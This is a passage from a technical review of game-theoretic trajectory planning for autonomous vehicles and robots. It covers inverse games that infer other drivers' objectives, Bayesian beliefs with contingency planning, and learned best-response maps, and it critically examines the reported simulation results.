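SGTP predicts the other cars by assuming that they rank their options with the same cost function as the ego car, including the weights for blocking and overtaking. That assumption was very nearly true in those SGTP races, because the opponents were also running SGTP, with their reference speed reduced by 10 per cent. Li and colleagues also tested a mild kind of prediction error by adding noise to the otherwise correct predicted paths. Even at the higher noise level, the wins stayed clean in 94 per cent of cases, mostly because the cars kept further apart.

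In one test that did mix planners, a car running a different MPC-based racing planner attacked two SGTP cars from behind over 105 trials. Li and colleagues call the result a successful defence, since fewer than 4 per cent of the attacker's wins were free of collisions. But trials stop early only for a collision, and these lasted 12 s on average, compared with 49 s when all three cars ran SGTP. The attacker may be mostly responsible, as it crashed about as quickly when racing copies of itself. Even so, the SGTP cars' clean record did not hold against an opponent with a different cost function.

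## Inferring the other driver's objective while driving

The solvers in the previous section need the other driver's cost function before they can start. Liu and colleagues built a planner that estimates the unknown part of that function from observed motion by solving an inverse game at every step while it drives.

In the ramp merge, the planner estimates only two numbers for each of the other drivers, the preferred speed and the preferred lane. It already has the rest of the cost function, the dynamics and all the constraints.

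### Fitting an equilibrium to observed motion

The planner uses maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method of choosing the parameter values under which the data would have been most probable. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown preferences, $Y$ for the recent observations, and $X$ and $U$ for the states and controls of all players. The problem is

$$\max_{\theta,\,X,\,U}\; p(Y \mid X, U) \quad \text{subject to } (X,U) \text{ being a GNE of the game } \Gamma(\theta).$$

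If the sensor noise is Gaussian, this is a least-squares problem, and the best-fitting preferences are those whose equilibrium passes closest to the observed positions. The starting state is also unknown, because the simulated sensors measure position and heading but not speed.

The equilibrium constraint is there because a driver's motion mixes preference with reaction. A car that slows down near a ramp may have a driver who likes to go slowly, or one who is making room. The one-step game with two cars shows how much this can matter. Suppose the ego planner does not have the other car's goal, which was −1, and writes it as $g$. The equilibrium conditions become

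$$4v_1 - 2v_2 = 2, \qquad -2v_1 + 4v_2 = g - 1,$$

and their solution is $v_1 = 1/2 + g/6$ and $v_2 = g/3$. If the other car drives at −1/3, the fit gives $g = -1$, which is correct. An estimator that ignored the other car's interest in the gap would expect $v_2 = g/2$ and put the goal at −2/3.

*LUCIDGames* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2020) estimates other drivers' objectives without derivatives. Its planner keeps a Gaussian estimate of each driver's desired speed, desired lane and aggressiveness. It uses ALGAMES to solve a game for each of a small spread of guesses, then shifts the estimate towards the guesses that best predicted the next observation. With two other cars, it solves 13 games per update, in parallel. In 50 simulations of each of three highway scenes, the prediction error fell from about 4 m to nearly that of a planner given the true objectives after about a second.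 Updates took 26 ms on average with three cars (standard deviation 38 ms) and 87 ms with four (standard deviation 94 ms).

LUCIDGames learned some preferences much faster than others. Over 12 seconds, the error in its estimate of desired speed fell by a factor of 100, while the error for aggressiveness only halved. Aggressiveness affects how a car moves only when another car is close, so the planner cannot estimate it from a distance. Le Cleac'h and colleagues argue that this does little harm because aggressiveness does not affect the planner's predictions until the cars are close, but by then the ego car may have little time to use what it learns.

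In *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations*, Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023) estimated the players' preferences and the true trajectory together in a single optimization, with all players' KKT conditions as constraints, which avoided solving a series of games. An older approach first smooths the noisy observations and then looks for preferences that fit the smoothed path. On 880 noisy recordings of a two-car game, the older approach produced unusable objectives 104 times when it observed the full state and 218 times when speed was missing, while the joint method never produced any. However, the tested version of the joint method leaves out inequality constraints, so if a car is at its speed limit or at the edge of the road, the estimator can attribute its motion only to the driver's preferences.

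### Differentiating through the solver

Liu and colleagues keep the inequality constraints. They treat the game solver as a function that takes $\theta$ and returns an equilibrium, and they improve their estimate of $\theta$ by gradient descent, which requires the derivative of the equilibrium with respect to $\theta$.

Let $z$ collect all the plans and multipliers, and let $F(z;\theta)$ be the stacked KKT conditions. The multiplier of a constraint with room to spare sits at its lower bound, zero. A small enough change in $\theta$ leaves it there, so its derivative is zero. Liu and colleagues call this the case of an *active bound*, although the constraint itself is slack. The remaining entries of $z$ are the plans and the multipliers of the constraints that the plans touch. Their bounds are *inactive*, and the corresponding rows of $F$ must equal zero both before and after the change. With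 bars marking these entries and rows, the implicit function theorem gives

$$\frac{d\bar z}{d\theta} = -A^{-1} b, \qquad A = \frac{\partial \bar F}{\partial \bar z}, \quad b = \frac{\partial \bar F}{\partial \theta}.$$

In the two-car example, $A$ is the symmetric matrix from before, with 4 on the diagonal and −2 off it. The formula gives a derivative of 1/6 for $v_1$ and 1/3 for $v_2$, matching the explicit solution. Starting from $g = 0$ with a step size of 3, gradient descent on the squared prediction error updates $g$ to −2/3, then −8/9, then −26/27.

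Now suppose that the other car's velocity cannot go below −1/4. Every goal below −3/4 then produces the same velocity, −1/4. The multiplier on the limit still changes with $g$, but the derivative of the velocity is zero, which can stall the estimate. For example, if the guess is −2 and the other car drives at −0.1, the prediction of −1/4 is wrong, but the gradient is zero, so the guess doesn't change. A complete stall is less likely with a full trajectory, because a car seldom touches a limit at every time step, but the car's motion still reveals less about its driver when constraints restrict it.

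At $g = -3/4$, the derivative of $v_2$ is 1/3 on one side and 0 on the other, and the method of Liu and colleagues picks one of the two. If the matrix has no inverse, the method uses a least-squares solution. Neither case came up in 100 simulations of a two-player game.

At each 0.1 s time step, the planner uses the last ten observations to update its estimate of the other driver's objective. It starts from its previous estimate and makes up to 30 gradient updates, solving a game for each one. It then solves the game again with the final estimate, looking one second ahead, and executes the first control.

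### The merging study

In the ramp-merge tests mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues ran 100 trials each with three, five and seven cars in total, starting the cars close together and at random speeds. Each of the other drivers had one of two lanes, chosen at random, and a preferred speed between 40 and 100 per cent of the maximum.

The table compares the adaptive planner with three others. The first solves the same game but uses each car's starting lane and speed as a fixed guess at its driver's preferences. The second infers preferences with the method of Peters and colleagues, without inequality constraints, and then plans with the full game. The third is the MPC planner with constant-velocity forecasts. Each cell gives the results for three, five and seven cars.

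| Planner | Collisions | Infeasible solves | Prediction error (m) | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive game | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 / 1 | 1.29 / 1.66 / 1.89 | 0.081 / 0.29 / 0.68 |
| Inference without inequality constraints | 0 / 1 / 7 | 1 / 4 / 22 | 1.32 / 1.70 / 2.01 | 0.060 / 0.28 / 0.63 |
| Fixed-guess game | 0 / 5 / 8 | 11 / 25 / 8 | 7.89 / 8.05 / 8.18 | 0.008 / 0.015 / 0.031 |
| Constant-velocity MPC | 28 / 44 / 43 | 218 / 552 / 848 | 2.40 / 2.87 / 3.07 | 0.009 / 0.014 / 0.027 |

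The fixed-guess game predicted the other cars far less accurately than constant-velocity MPC did but had far fewer collisions, so prediction accuracy cannot explain most of the safety gain. A more likely reason is that the fixed-guess planner assumes the other cars will help avoid a collision, as the simulated cars did. The MPC planner does not assume this and often found no feasible plan.

Inference cut the remaining collisions from five to none with five cars and from eight to one with seven. However, the fixed guess was unusually poor, because the simulation drew starting speeds and preferred speeds separately, so a car's starting speed gave no clue to its driver's preferred speed. A guess based on the average driver might have narrowed the gap.

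Leaving inequality constraints out of the inference hardly affected the prediction error, but with seven cars it led to seven collisions instead of one. It also made the estimated preferences much less accurate. Quite different objectives can produce nearly the same motion over one second, so a good short-term prediction is weak evidence that the planner has found the right objective.

The ego car's cost was not significantly higher than in a game solved with the true objectives. However, the test could easily have missed a real increase, because the mean cost with seven cars was 1.60 with a standard error of 1.19.

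With three, five and seven cars, the adaptive planner took about 10, 19 and 22 times as long as the fixed-guess game. These ratios closely match the average number of gradient updates (11.0, 19.2 and 22.7), so nearly all the extra time goes into solving the game repeatedly. Only the three-car case fits within the 0.1 s step on average, and Liu and colleagues report no percentiles to show how often it overran. With seven cars, the planner needed 0.68 s to choose a control for the next 0.1 s. The low collision counts with five and seven cars therefore apply to a simulation that pauses while the planner computes, whereas real traffic keeps moving.

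A better first guess reduces the number of updates. Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the other drivers' preferences from recent observations, backpropagating through the differentiable solver. In the seven-car merge, starting from the network's guess cut computation by more than 60 per cent with only a slight loss in performance. A 60 per cent cut would reduce the mean time to about 0.27 s, which is still too long for a 0.1 s step.

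They also tested the planner on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, which had to follow a target without hitting it or knowing its goal. The target was another Jackal in one test and a person in the other. The robot inferred the goal and avoided collisions both times, with an average computation time of 0.035 s. In 100 simulations of the same task, the adaptive planner collided twice and constant-velocity MPC 13 times. The person is the only opponent in the study whose behaviour did not come from a planner. But following one person at no more than 0.8 m/s is much easier than merging, and the robot tests were demonstrations without a count of successes and failures.

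### When the other driver has a different kind of objective

The simulated drivers played the same kind of game that the ego planner assumes, so some values of the unknown parameters were always exactly right. The study shows that the planner can find those values quickly, but not what happens when no values are right.

In the two-car example, suppose the other driver does not care about the gap at all, perhaps because they have not noticed the ego car. They drive at −0.5 whatever the ego car does. The ego planner's model still contains the gap term, so the planner infers a goal of −1.5 from this velocity. That goal fits the observed velocity perfectly, and the ego car even chooses the right velocity, 0.25.

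The mistake shows only when the ego car's goal changes. If that goal moves from 1 to 2, the planner predicts that the other car will slow to −1/3 in response, but the other car stays at −0.5. The planner then revises the inferred goal to −2, although the other driver has not changed. It models an inattentive driver as one in a hurry, and it keeps predicting a reaction that will not happen.

Frequent replanning limits the damage, because each new observation corrects the prediction for the current situation. Replanning cannot help if the ego car has already moved into a gap that it expected the other driver to widen. If the estimate changes suddenly when only the ego car's plan has changed, that could serve as a warning, but Liu and colleagues did not test for this.

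The other drivers in these studies also have more information than real drivers would. *LUCIDGames*, by Le Cleac'h and colleagues, explicitly assumes that the other agents are "ideal" players who know everyone's true objectives, so the robot does not have to estimate their estimates. The experiments loosened this assumption by giving the other agents noisy versions of the objectives, and the method still worked well. These agents were less accurate but still played the same game.

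Even when the assumed form of the driver's objective is correct, maximum likelihood gives a single estimate, no matter how little evidence there is. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) therefore keeps a distribution over objectives.

### Faster inference and richer costs in 2026

In *Aerial GRIPPER* (September 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues made the gradient method faster and used it on a drone that catches a moving target. The target tries to reach a fixed goal while staying away from the drone. The drone's planner is given the goal's position and infers how the target weighs reaching it against escaping and saving effort.

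The gradient formula requires a matrix inverse. Chen and colleagues replace it with repeated matrix–vector products, computed without building the matrix. They also simplify the derivative by holding the drone's plan fixed when calculating how the target's plan changes. In the two-car example, this shortcut would give 1/4 instead of 1/3 for the other car's derivative, so the estimate would still move in the right direction but in smaller steps.

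In simulation, a planning step took 19.67 ms on average, compared with 28.55 ms for the gradient method of Liu and colleagues and 78.71 ms for the method of Peters and colleagues. Both gradient methods caught the target in every trial, and that of Peters and colleagues did so in 96 per cent. Faster computation therefore improved the success rate only a little. Modelling the target's reaction mattered much more, since a planner that forecast a constant velocity for the target succeeded in only 58 per cent of trials.

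Prediction accuracy was again a poor indicator of success. With 10-step plans, the prediction error was only 1.4 mm, but the drone failed to catch the target. With 20-step plans, the error rose to 8.1 mm and the drone succeeded, apparently because it could plan far enough ahead to cut the target off.

In hardware tests, the drone caught a small ground robot in all five attempts. The planner ran 20 times a second on a ground computer, using positions from an external motion-capture system, and the estimate took about four seconds to settle. Chen and colleagues had to retune the inference for the real drone. The robot moved at no more than 0.25 m/s, and its path came from a game planner that had the drone's true objective. The robot did not follow that path exactly, so the test included some execution error, but the form of the objective was still correct. Chen and colleagues say abrupt manoeuvres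 or sudden changes of strategy could cause difficulties.

They argue that assuming a rational target is safe, because a target that evades badly is generally easier to catch. That may be true of a chase, but in merging, a driver who behaves irrationally makes a collision more likely. The method also replaces hard constraints with penalties in the cost function. This suits a drone that is trying to make contact, but for a merging car, someone would again have to choose a penalty large enough to keep the cars apart.

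In *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (August 2026), Liu, Niu and colleagues aimed for a richer model of behaviour. A neural network takes one second of every agent's motion, plus a map if there is one, and outputs the weights that each agent's cost function gives to reaching a goal, keeping away from others, staying in lane and saving effort. The network is trained in advance, so the planner needs no gradient updates while it drives.

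The game also allows for agents who are not perfectly rational. It penalizes each agent for departing from a reference policy that the planner builds from demonstrated behaviour. The penalty is up to ten times as strong near other agents and obstacles as in open space, so the planned motion stays closest to the reference where a collision is most likely.

In 50 simulated merges with five cars, Liu, Niu and colleagues counted no collisions with their full method, one when they fixed the penalty's strength, and two when they replaced the network with a gradient-based estimate. The method of Peters and colleagues had three, and constant-velocity MPC had six. These differences are small for 50 trials. The gap was wider when 20 agents had to swap places, with four collisions for the full method, 15 for the method of Peters and colleagues, and 12 for MPC. With four agents, however, the full method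 and MPC had two each. Liu, Niu and colleagues also describe 500 trials of the swapping task as collision-free, which is hard to reconcile with these counts.

The demonstrations used to train the network in simulation came from a game solver, so they share the weakness of the merging study. Liu, Niu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest replacing them with recorded traffic. For their hardware test, they trained on demonstrations people gave with a joystick. Two TurtleBots (small indoor robots) then swapped places and crossed paths with a person, without access to anyone else's goal. Planning took 35 ms per step on average, within the 100 ms available.

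## Planning with a belief over the other driver's objective

Planning with a single estimate of the other driver's objective works once the driver's motion has revealed what they want, but the ego car may have to commit before then. Suppose an oncoming car may go straight through an intersection or turn left across the ego car's path. Until it begins to turn, its motion is nearly the same in both cases.

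In *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games*, Liu, Peters and colleagues (2024) calculated how well each possible goal position explained the oncoming car's motion in this situation. Goals across a large area fitted about equally well, but the maximum-likelihood estimator returns only one, and it repeatedly placed the goal directly ahead of the oncoming car. The ego car therefore planned to drive through, and when the other car turned left, it could no longer avoid a collision.

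A *belief* gives a probability to every candidate objective $\theta$ instead of selecting one. Bayes' rule combines two factors:

$$p(\theta \mid y) \propto p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

The likelihood $p(y \mid \theta)$ measures how well $\theta$ explains the observed motion $y$, and the prior $p(\theta)$ is how common drivers with objective $\theta$ are. Maximum likelihood leaves out the prior, which amounts to treating all objectives as equally common.

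For example, suppose that half of all drivers turn left and the rest go straight, that position measurements have a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and that the other car is measured exactly where a driver going straight would be. If a left-turning driver would be only 0.1 m from that point, the probability of "straight" rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent. If a left-turning driver would be 1 m away, it rises to 88 per cent. Maximum likelihood selects "straight" in both cases and gives the planner no indication that the two objectives were almost equally likely in the first.

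### Learning the belief from past interactions

Computing a belief directly requires solving a game for many candidate objectives at every step. LUCIDGames needs fewer candidates because it assumes the belief is Gaussian, but a Gaussian has only one peak, so it cannot represent a belief that the other driver wants either to turn left or to go straight.

Liu and colleagues move the heavy computation into training. They use a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a pair of neural networks that learns to compress data into a few random numbers and reconstruct the data from them. The first network, the encoder, takes both cars' last 15 positions and headings and outputs a Gaussian distribution over 16 numbers, $z$. The second, the decoder, turns a sample of $z$ into game parameters, here the two coordinates of the other driver's goal. A game solver then computes the equilibrium for that goal, and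 training compares it with the observed motion.

Because the solver turns the decoder's output into the reconstruction, the decoder can reduce the error only by producing numbers that work as a goal position. In an ordinary VAE, a network produces the reconstruction directly, so nothing inside it needs to correspond to a goal.

Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid y)}\big[\log p(y \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid y)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

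where $q(z \mid y)$ is the encoder's distribution and $p(z)$ is a standard Gaussian. The first term rewards samples whose equilibria match the observations. The second penalizes the encoder for moving away from the standard Gaussian, so it does so only when the observations justify it. The gradients pass through the solver by the implicit-function formula from the previous section. Nobody has to label the training data with the drivers' true goals.

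Decoding samples from $p(z)$ gives the learned prior, and decoding samples from $q(z \mid y)$ gives the belief after observing $y$. Because the decoder is nonlinear, it can map samples from a single Gaussian over $z$ to two separate clusters of goals.

Training took 14 hours on 560 simulated interactions, split into 34,600 short observations. Once trained, the networks produce a belief without a game solver, and drawing 1,000 sample goals takes about 7 ms.

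A second experiment tested whether the belief stays broad when observations reveal little about the driver's preference. One car follows another in a single lane, and the estimator infers the rear driver's preferred speed, which is usually near either 6 or 14 m/s. If the front car is faster than that speed, the rear car drives at its preferred speed and the belief narrows to a single peak around the right value. If the front car is slower, the rear car has to match it whatever its driver prefers, and the belief stays broad, with two peaks, close to the prior. A constraint hides the preference here, as the speed limit did in the two-car example, but now the planner's belief reflects the uncertainty.

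### One opening, several continuations

The planner cannot simply average the sampled goals, since a point midway between "left" and "straight" is a goal that no driver has. Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, developed a planner that keeps the possibilities separate. It computes one ego trajectory $Z_1^\theta$ for each hypothesis $\theta$ about the other player, but all of them must start with the same controls:

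$$\min \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, J_1(Z_1^\theta, Z_2^\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_{1,k}^{\theta} = u_{1,k}^{\theta'} \ \text{ for } k < t_b.$$

Here $b(\theta)$ is the probability of hypothesis $\theta$ about the other player's objective. Under each hypothesis, the other player best-responds to the ego trajectory planned for that hypothesis. The collision constraints apply under every hypothesis, so the opening segment that the ego trajectories share must leave a safe continuation for each.

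The *branching time* $t_b$ is when the planner expects to have identified the true hypothesis. If the trajectories share no controls, the ego car has to pick a branch immediately, so the planner relies on a single guess again. If they share every control, the ego car has to follow one plan that suits all the hypotheses. If a pedestrian might walk to either side of the road, for example, such a plan brakes hard because both sides look blocked. To estimate $t_b$, the planner simulates what it would observe under each hypothesis and finds when its belief would become nearly certain in all cases.

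Peters and colleagues tested the idea in simulation with this pedestrian and with a highway overtaking manoeuvre. The planners that kept several hypotheses all failed in less than 1 per cent of trials, and those that used a single forecast failed significantly more often. Among the planners with several hypotheses, those that anticipated future certainty had a lower cost than those that assumed the uncertainty would last for the whole plan. However, the simulated players always followed one of the planner's hypotheses, which came from a fixed list.

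Liu and colleagues sort their 1,000 sampled goals into two clusters and pass the clusters to this kind of planner. Two is the right number for their intersection because its designers gave drivers two kinds of goal. On a real road, a planner would also have to determine the number of clusters.

### The intersection study

Liu and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials at the intersection. They drew the opponent's goal with equal probability from a left-turn cluster and a straight-ahead cluster, and varied the ego car's starting position so that either car might arrive first. The opponent solved the same game with both cars' true objectives.

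They compared six planners in three settings. In the first, the opponent turns left and passes through the intersection before the ego car, which has to recognize the turn and yield. In the second, the opponent also turns left, but the ego car reaches the intersection first and can pass ahead of it. In the third, the opponent goes straight and safety is easy to achieve, so the planners are compared only on cost. The table gives collision rates for the two left-turn settings.

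| Planner | Goal it plans with | Opponent first | Ego car first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth (GT) | The true goal | 0% by definition | 0% by definition |
| Bayesian, planning in expectation (B-PinE) | Two clusters from the whole belief | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Bayesian, maximum a posteriori (B-MAP) | The most probable goal in the belief | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood, random start (R-MLE) | The best-fitting goal, searching from a random point | 17.05% | 7.59% |
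| Maximum likelihood, prior start (BP-MLE) | The best-fitting goal, searching from a sample of the learned prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| Static Bayesian prior (St-BP) | A sample of the learned prior, never updated | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Liu and colleagues count a "collision" in this table when the cars come closer than they ever did in the trials with the ground-truth planner, which knew the true goal. The cars did not necessarily touch. Their cost functions penalize coming closer than a preferred distance but do not forbid it. The rate measures how often uncertainty about the goal led to a closer pass than full information ever did, not how often real cars would have hit each other. The ground-truth planner has no collisions by definition, so the rate cannot show whether that planner is itself safe. The threshold is set by the closest pass in the ground-truth trials, so a single unusually close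 pass there would lower it and could lower every other planner's collision rate too.

The same threshold applies to all the planners, so the comparison between them is still useful. The percentages correspond to about 129 trials in the first setting and 580 in the second. In the first setting, R-MLE had 22 collisions, B-MAP had one and B-PinE had none. B-MAP commits to a single goal, as R-MLE does, so nearly all of the improvement came from a better estimate of the goal. The study can hardly show whether preparing for both goals added anything in that setting. B-MAP probably does well because the prior limits it to goals that drivers actually have, so slight evidence of a turn is enough to move its estimate to the left-turn cluster.

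Starting the maximum-likelihood search from the learned prior prevented only one of the 22 collisions. When many goals fit equally well, changing the starting point only changes which of them the search happens to return. St-BP, which draws a goal from the prior and never updates it, had 23 collisions in the same setting, so maximum-likelihood inference was barely better.

The case for planning with the whole belief is stronger in the second setting, where B-PinE had five collisions and B-MAP had 13. When the cars arrived at almost the same time, B-MAP sometimes accelerated together with the opponent, and then both had to brake. B-PinE avoided this and also had a lower cost. In the other settings, B-PinE's caution was a disadvantage. Its cost was slightly higher than B-MAP's when the opponent turned first, and it was needlessly conservative in a few trials where the opponent went straight.

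### Time to plan for several futures

The 7 ms covers only the inference. The ego car then has to solve a game against both versions of the opponent, and *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, the extended 2026 version of the work, does not report how long that step takes.

Timings on a similar problem suggest that solving this game could take much longer than the inference. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (Schweppe and Schmuck, 2025) timed solvers on a crosswalk scene from Peters and colleagues. With 15-step plans, the length used at the intersection, two existing solvers averaged 66 and 432 ms. The faster one had a standard deviation of 245 ms, nearly four times its mean, which suggests that some runs took far longer than average.

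Their own solver took 2 ms per solve on average. It replaces the constraints with penalties, so it has no multipliers to solve for, and its trajectories differ slightly from the reference solution. It also ran 20 times a second on a small indoor robot. The benchmark measured only solve time, so it does not show whether the approximation affects safety.

The number of scenarios grows quickly with the number of drivers, because the planner has to consider every combination of their intentions. Four drivers with two possible intentions each give 16 scenarios. Drivers may also reveal their intentions at different times, which a single branching time cannot represent. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) gives each driver a separate branching time. Its solver handles the scenarios in parallel and repeatedly adjusts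 the results until the ego trajectories agree wherever they have to share controls.

They tested this on 100 simulated encounters in which a robot had to pass two people, one after the other. The robot succeeded if it passed both within the time limit without a safety violation. The success rate rose from 66 per cent with one branching time to 94 per cent with several. Both versions succeeded in 62 encounters, so the version with several branching times failed in four that the other completed. In some of its failures, the robot stopped and could not get going again. In others, the solver had not converged and the plan broke the safety distance.

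The mean solve time fell from 1.72 to 0.46 s, but the simulation advances in steps of 0.2 s, so an average solve still lasts more than two simulation steps. In a demonstration with 16 scenarios, the median solve time was 2.14 s.

### Adding camera images

The planner has no motion history for a car that has just come into view, but the car's appearance may help predict where it is going. The 2026 version therefore feeds the encoder an image of the opponent along with its trajectory. The tests ran each version of the planner 500 times in CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic graphics.

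In one test, car colour stood in for turn signals, with blue cars always turning left and red cars always going straight. When the opponent turned left and arrived first, the collision rate was 0.0 per cent with images and 1.57 per cent without. In the other test, a fifth of the opponents were trucks, which never turned left, while cars turned left half the time. The collision rate for left-turning cars was 0.58 per cent with images and 1.73 per cent without. Each difference amounts to about two collisions, which is weak evidence that images improve safety.

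The benefit for comfort was clearer. When a truck approached, the planner with images immediately inferred that the truck would go straight. Without images, the ego car steered to avoid a possible left turn by the truck until it had almost passed.

These cues were completely reliable in both training and testing. Trucks and red cars never turned left. Real drivers forget to signal or signal by mistake, and the tests do not show how the planner would respond to a misleading cue.

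### When the true objective is not in the belief

The intersection study has the same limitation, because the test goals came from the same two clusters as the training goals. No opponent turned right, made a U-turn or stopped to let out a passenger.

In such cases, a belief can assign high probability to a wrong hypothesis. In the earlier example, suppose the other car turns right, while the planner considers only "straight" and "left". If the car is 1 m from where "straight" predicts and 2 m from where "left" predicts, Bayes' rule gives "straight" a probability of 99.8 per cent, because the calculation only compares the two hypotheses, and the observation fits "straight" poorly but "left" far worse. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) criticises robots that learn objectives from people for treating what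 a person does as evidence about which hypothesis is right, without checking whether any of them is.

*BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes software for this kind of inference, warns that when real data differ from the training data, a trained network's output may no longer match what Bayes' rule gives for the assumed model. The reported uncertainty is then unreliable, so the planner could be overconfident even about goals the network was trained on. A maximum-likelihood search over all positions might handle the right turn better, since no prior restricts it to the two familiar clusters.

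A planner can recover more easily from a prior that gives the true intention too little probability than from one that excludes it. In one simulated case in *Deception Game* (2023), a robot car initially assigned a 92 per cent probability to a pedestrian not crossing the road and 1 per cent to each alternative. When the pedestrian crossed, the car's belief shifted quickly and it slowed in time. It could recover because crossing was already among the intentions it considered.

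## A learned response map in place of the other car's objective

An inverse-game planner needs a formula for the other driver's objective before it can estimate the parameters, and it will be wrong about any driver the formula does not cover. Rabbani and colleagues instead use a function, learned in advance, that takes the ego car's plan and returns the other car's response. The other driver's objective affects the ego car only through what the driver does, so an accurate function would be all the planner needs.

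### Replacing half of the equilibrium conditions

ALGAMES and DG-SQP both stack the KKT conditions of the two players. Rabbani and colleagues delete the other player's conditions, along with its multipliers, and put a single equation in their place. Let $h_1$ collect the ego car's dynamics and other equality constraints, and let $g_1$ collect its inequality constraints, including the safety distance. The reduced system is

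$$\nabla_{Z_1} J_1(Z_1,Z_2) + \nabla h_1(Z_1)^\top \lambda_1 + \nabla_{Z_1} g_1(Z_1,Z_2)^\top \mu_1 = 0,$$

$$h_1(Z_1) = 0, \qquad g_1(Z_1,Z_2) \le 0, \qquad \mu_1 \ge 0, \qquad \mu_1^\top g_1(Z_1,Z_2) = 0,$$

$$Z_2 = \mathcal{B}_2(Z_1).$$

The first two lines are the ego car's KKT conditions, and the last line is the response map. The other car's objective and private constraints no longer appear because the map reflects them.

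The other car's plan $Z_2$ remains a separate unknown, and the first line contains derivatives with respect to $Z_1$ only. The ego car therefore optimizes against a fixed $Z_2$, as a Nash player does. In the one-step example with two cars, differentiating the cost before substituting the map gave a velocity of 1/3, while substituting the map first gave the leader's answer, 0.4.

A separate variable does not guarantee the Nash answer, though. Suppose a programmer gives an ordinary optimizer the cost $J_1$, lets it vary both plans, and adds the map as a constraint. The optimizer then attaches a multiplier $\nu$ to the map, and the ego car's condition in the two-car example becomes

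$$4v_1 - 2v_2 - 2 - \tfrac12 \nu = 0, \qquad \nu = 2(v_1 - v_2 - \tfrac12).$$

Together with the map, this gives $v_1 = 0.4$ again. The extra term makes the ego car a leader because it includes the slope of the map in the ego car's decision. Rabbani and colleagues use IPOPT, a general-purpose optimizer, and describe the ego car as optimal against a fixed $Z_2$, so their implementation must omit this term.

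The difference between a Nash player and a leader matters in their racing game, where the ego car's cost rises with the other car's final progress. A Nash player ignores that term, as in Zhu and Borrelli's 2024 races, but a leader would look for plans that slow the other car down.

A month later, *Asymmetric Nash Seeking via Best–Response Maps* (Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari, 2026) gave a simpler algorithm that makes the separation explicit. It evaluates the map at the current ego plan to get the other car's reply, takes one gradient step on the ego cost with that reply held fixed, moves the result back inside the ego car's limits if necessary, and repeats. It never differentiates the map. In the two-car example, with a step size of 0.2, the ego plan goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.28 and 0.312 as it converges to 1/3.

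### What an exact map guarantees

Rabbani and colleagues give a theorem that, if the map is exact and standard regularity conditions hold, any converged solution of the reduced problem is a local open-loop GNE of the original game. In their argument, the last equation makes $Z_2$ a best response to $Z_1$, and the ego car's KKT conditions are supposed to make $Z_1$ a local best response to $Z_2$.

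The second half needs another assumption. *Learning Dynamic Games for Cooperative Iterative Tasks* (2026) gives the standard result that every GNE satisfies the combined KKT conditions if the constraints are suitably regular. The theorem needs the converse, which regular constraints do not guarantee.

The earlier case of a car stuck behind a slower one becomes a counterexample if the car in front is parked. Let the parked car stand at the origin, where its driver wants to stay. Its exact response to any permitted ego position is to remain there. The ego car chooses a position $(x,y)$, wants to be at $(2,0)$, and must keep a distance of at least 1:

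$$\min\ \tfrac12 (x-2)^2 + \tfrac12 y^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - x^2 - y^2 \le 0.$$

At $(-1,0)$, directly behind the parked car, the gradient of the cost is $(-3,0)$ and the gradient of the constraint is $(2,0)$. A multiplier of 1.5 makes them cancel, so the KKT conditions hold. But the ego car can lower its cost by moving around the safety circle in either direction, because the cost at an angle $\theta$ from this point is $2.5 + 2\cos\theta$, which is highest at $\theta = 0$. The reduced system has a solution that is not a local equilibrium, even though the map is exact and the ego cost is convex. This happens because the collision constraint removes a disc from the middle of the space.

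Second-order conditions close the gap. Let $H$ be the curvature of the ego car's Lagrangian with respect to its own plan, and let the rows of $A$ be the gradients of its dynamics and of the inequality constraints that the plan touches. If each of those inequality constraints has a positive multiplier, the solution is a strict local minimum when

$$p^\top H p > 0 \quad \text{for every } p \ne 0 \text{ with } A p = 0.$$

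The cost must curve upwards in every direction that the tight constraints leave open. Behind the parked car, the open direction is sideways, and the cost curves downwards in that direction, with a curvature of −2.

Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, test this condition without searching through the directions. They build the matrix

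$$K = \begin{pmatrix} H & A^\top \\ A & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and count the signs of its eigenvalues. If a player has $d$ variables and $t$ independent tight constraints, the matrix must have exactly $d$ positive eigenvalues, $t$ negative ones and no zeros. The parked-car example requires two positive and one negative, but has one positive and two negative. A sparse factorization gives the signs without calculating the eigenvalues themselves.

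Zhang and Tsiotras combined this test with a curvature correction and up to ten starting guesses. In 100 random merging games of each size, this produced certified local equilibria in every game with two to seven cars and in 98 per cent of those with eight. A response-map planner could use the same test with less computation, since an exact map already accounts for the other player's response and only the ego car needs checking.

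Convexity would also close the gap. In the follow-up, Rabbani and colleagues assume that each player's permitted plans form a fixed convex set and that the ego cost is convex in the ego plan. A KKT point is then a global minimum for the ego player. They also prove that there is only one equilibrium if the response is unique and

$$\mu > L_{12} L_2,$$

where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the ego cost, $L_{12}$ limits how strongly the other player's plan can change the slope of that cost, and $L_2$ limits how strongly the other player reacts. In the two-car example these are 4, 2 and 1/2, so the condition holds easily. However, a fixed set for each player rules out a shared safety distance, because the positions open to one car then depend on where the other is. The follow-up leaves shared constraints to future work, so its guarantees do not cover the racing game.

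### Who gives way under a shared constraint

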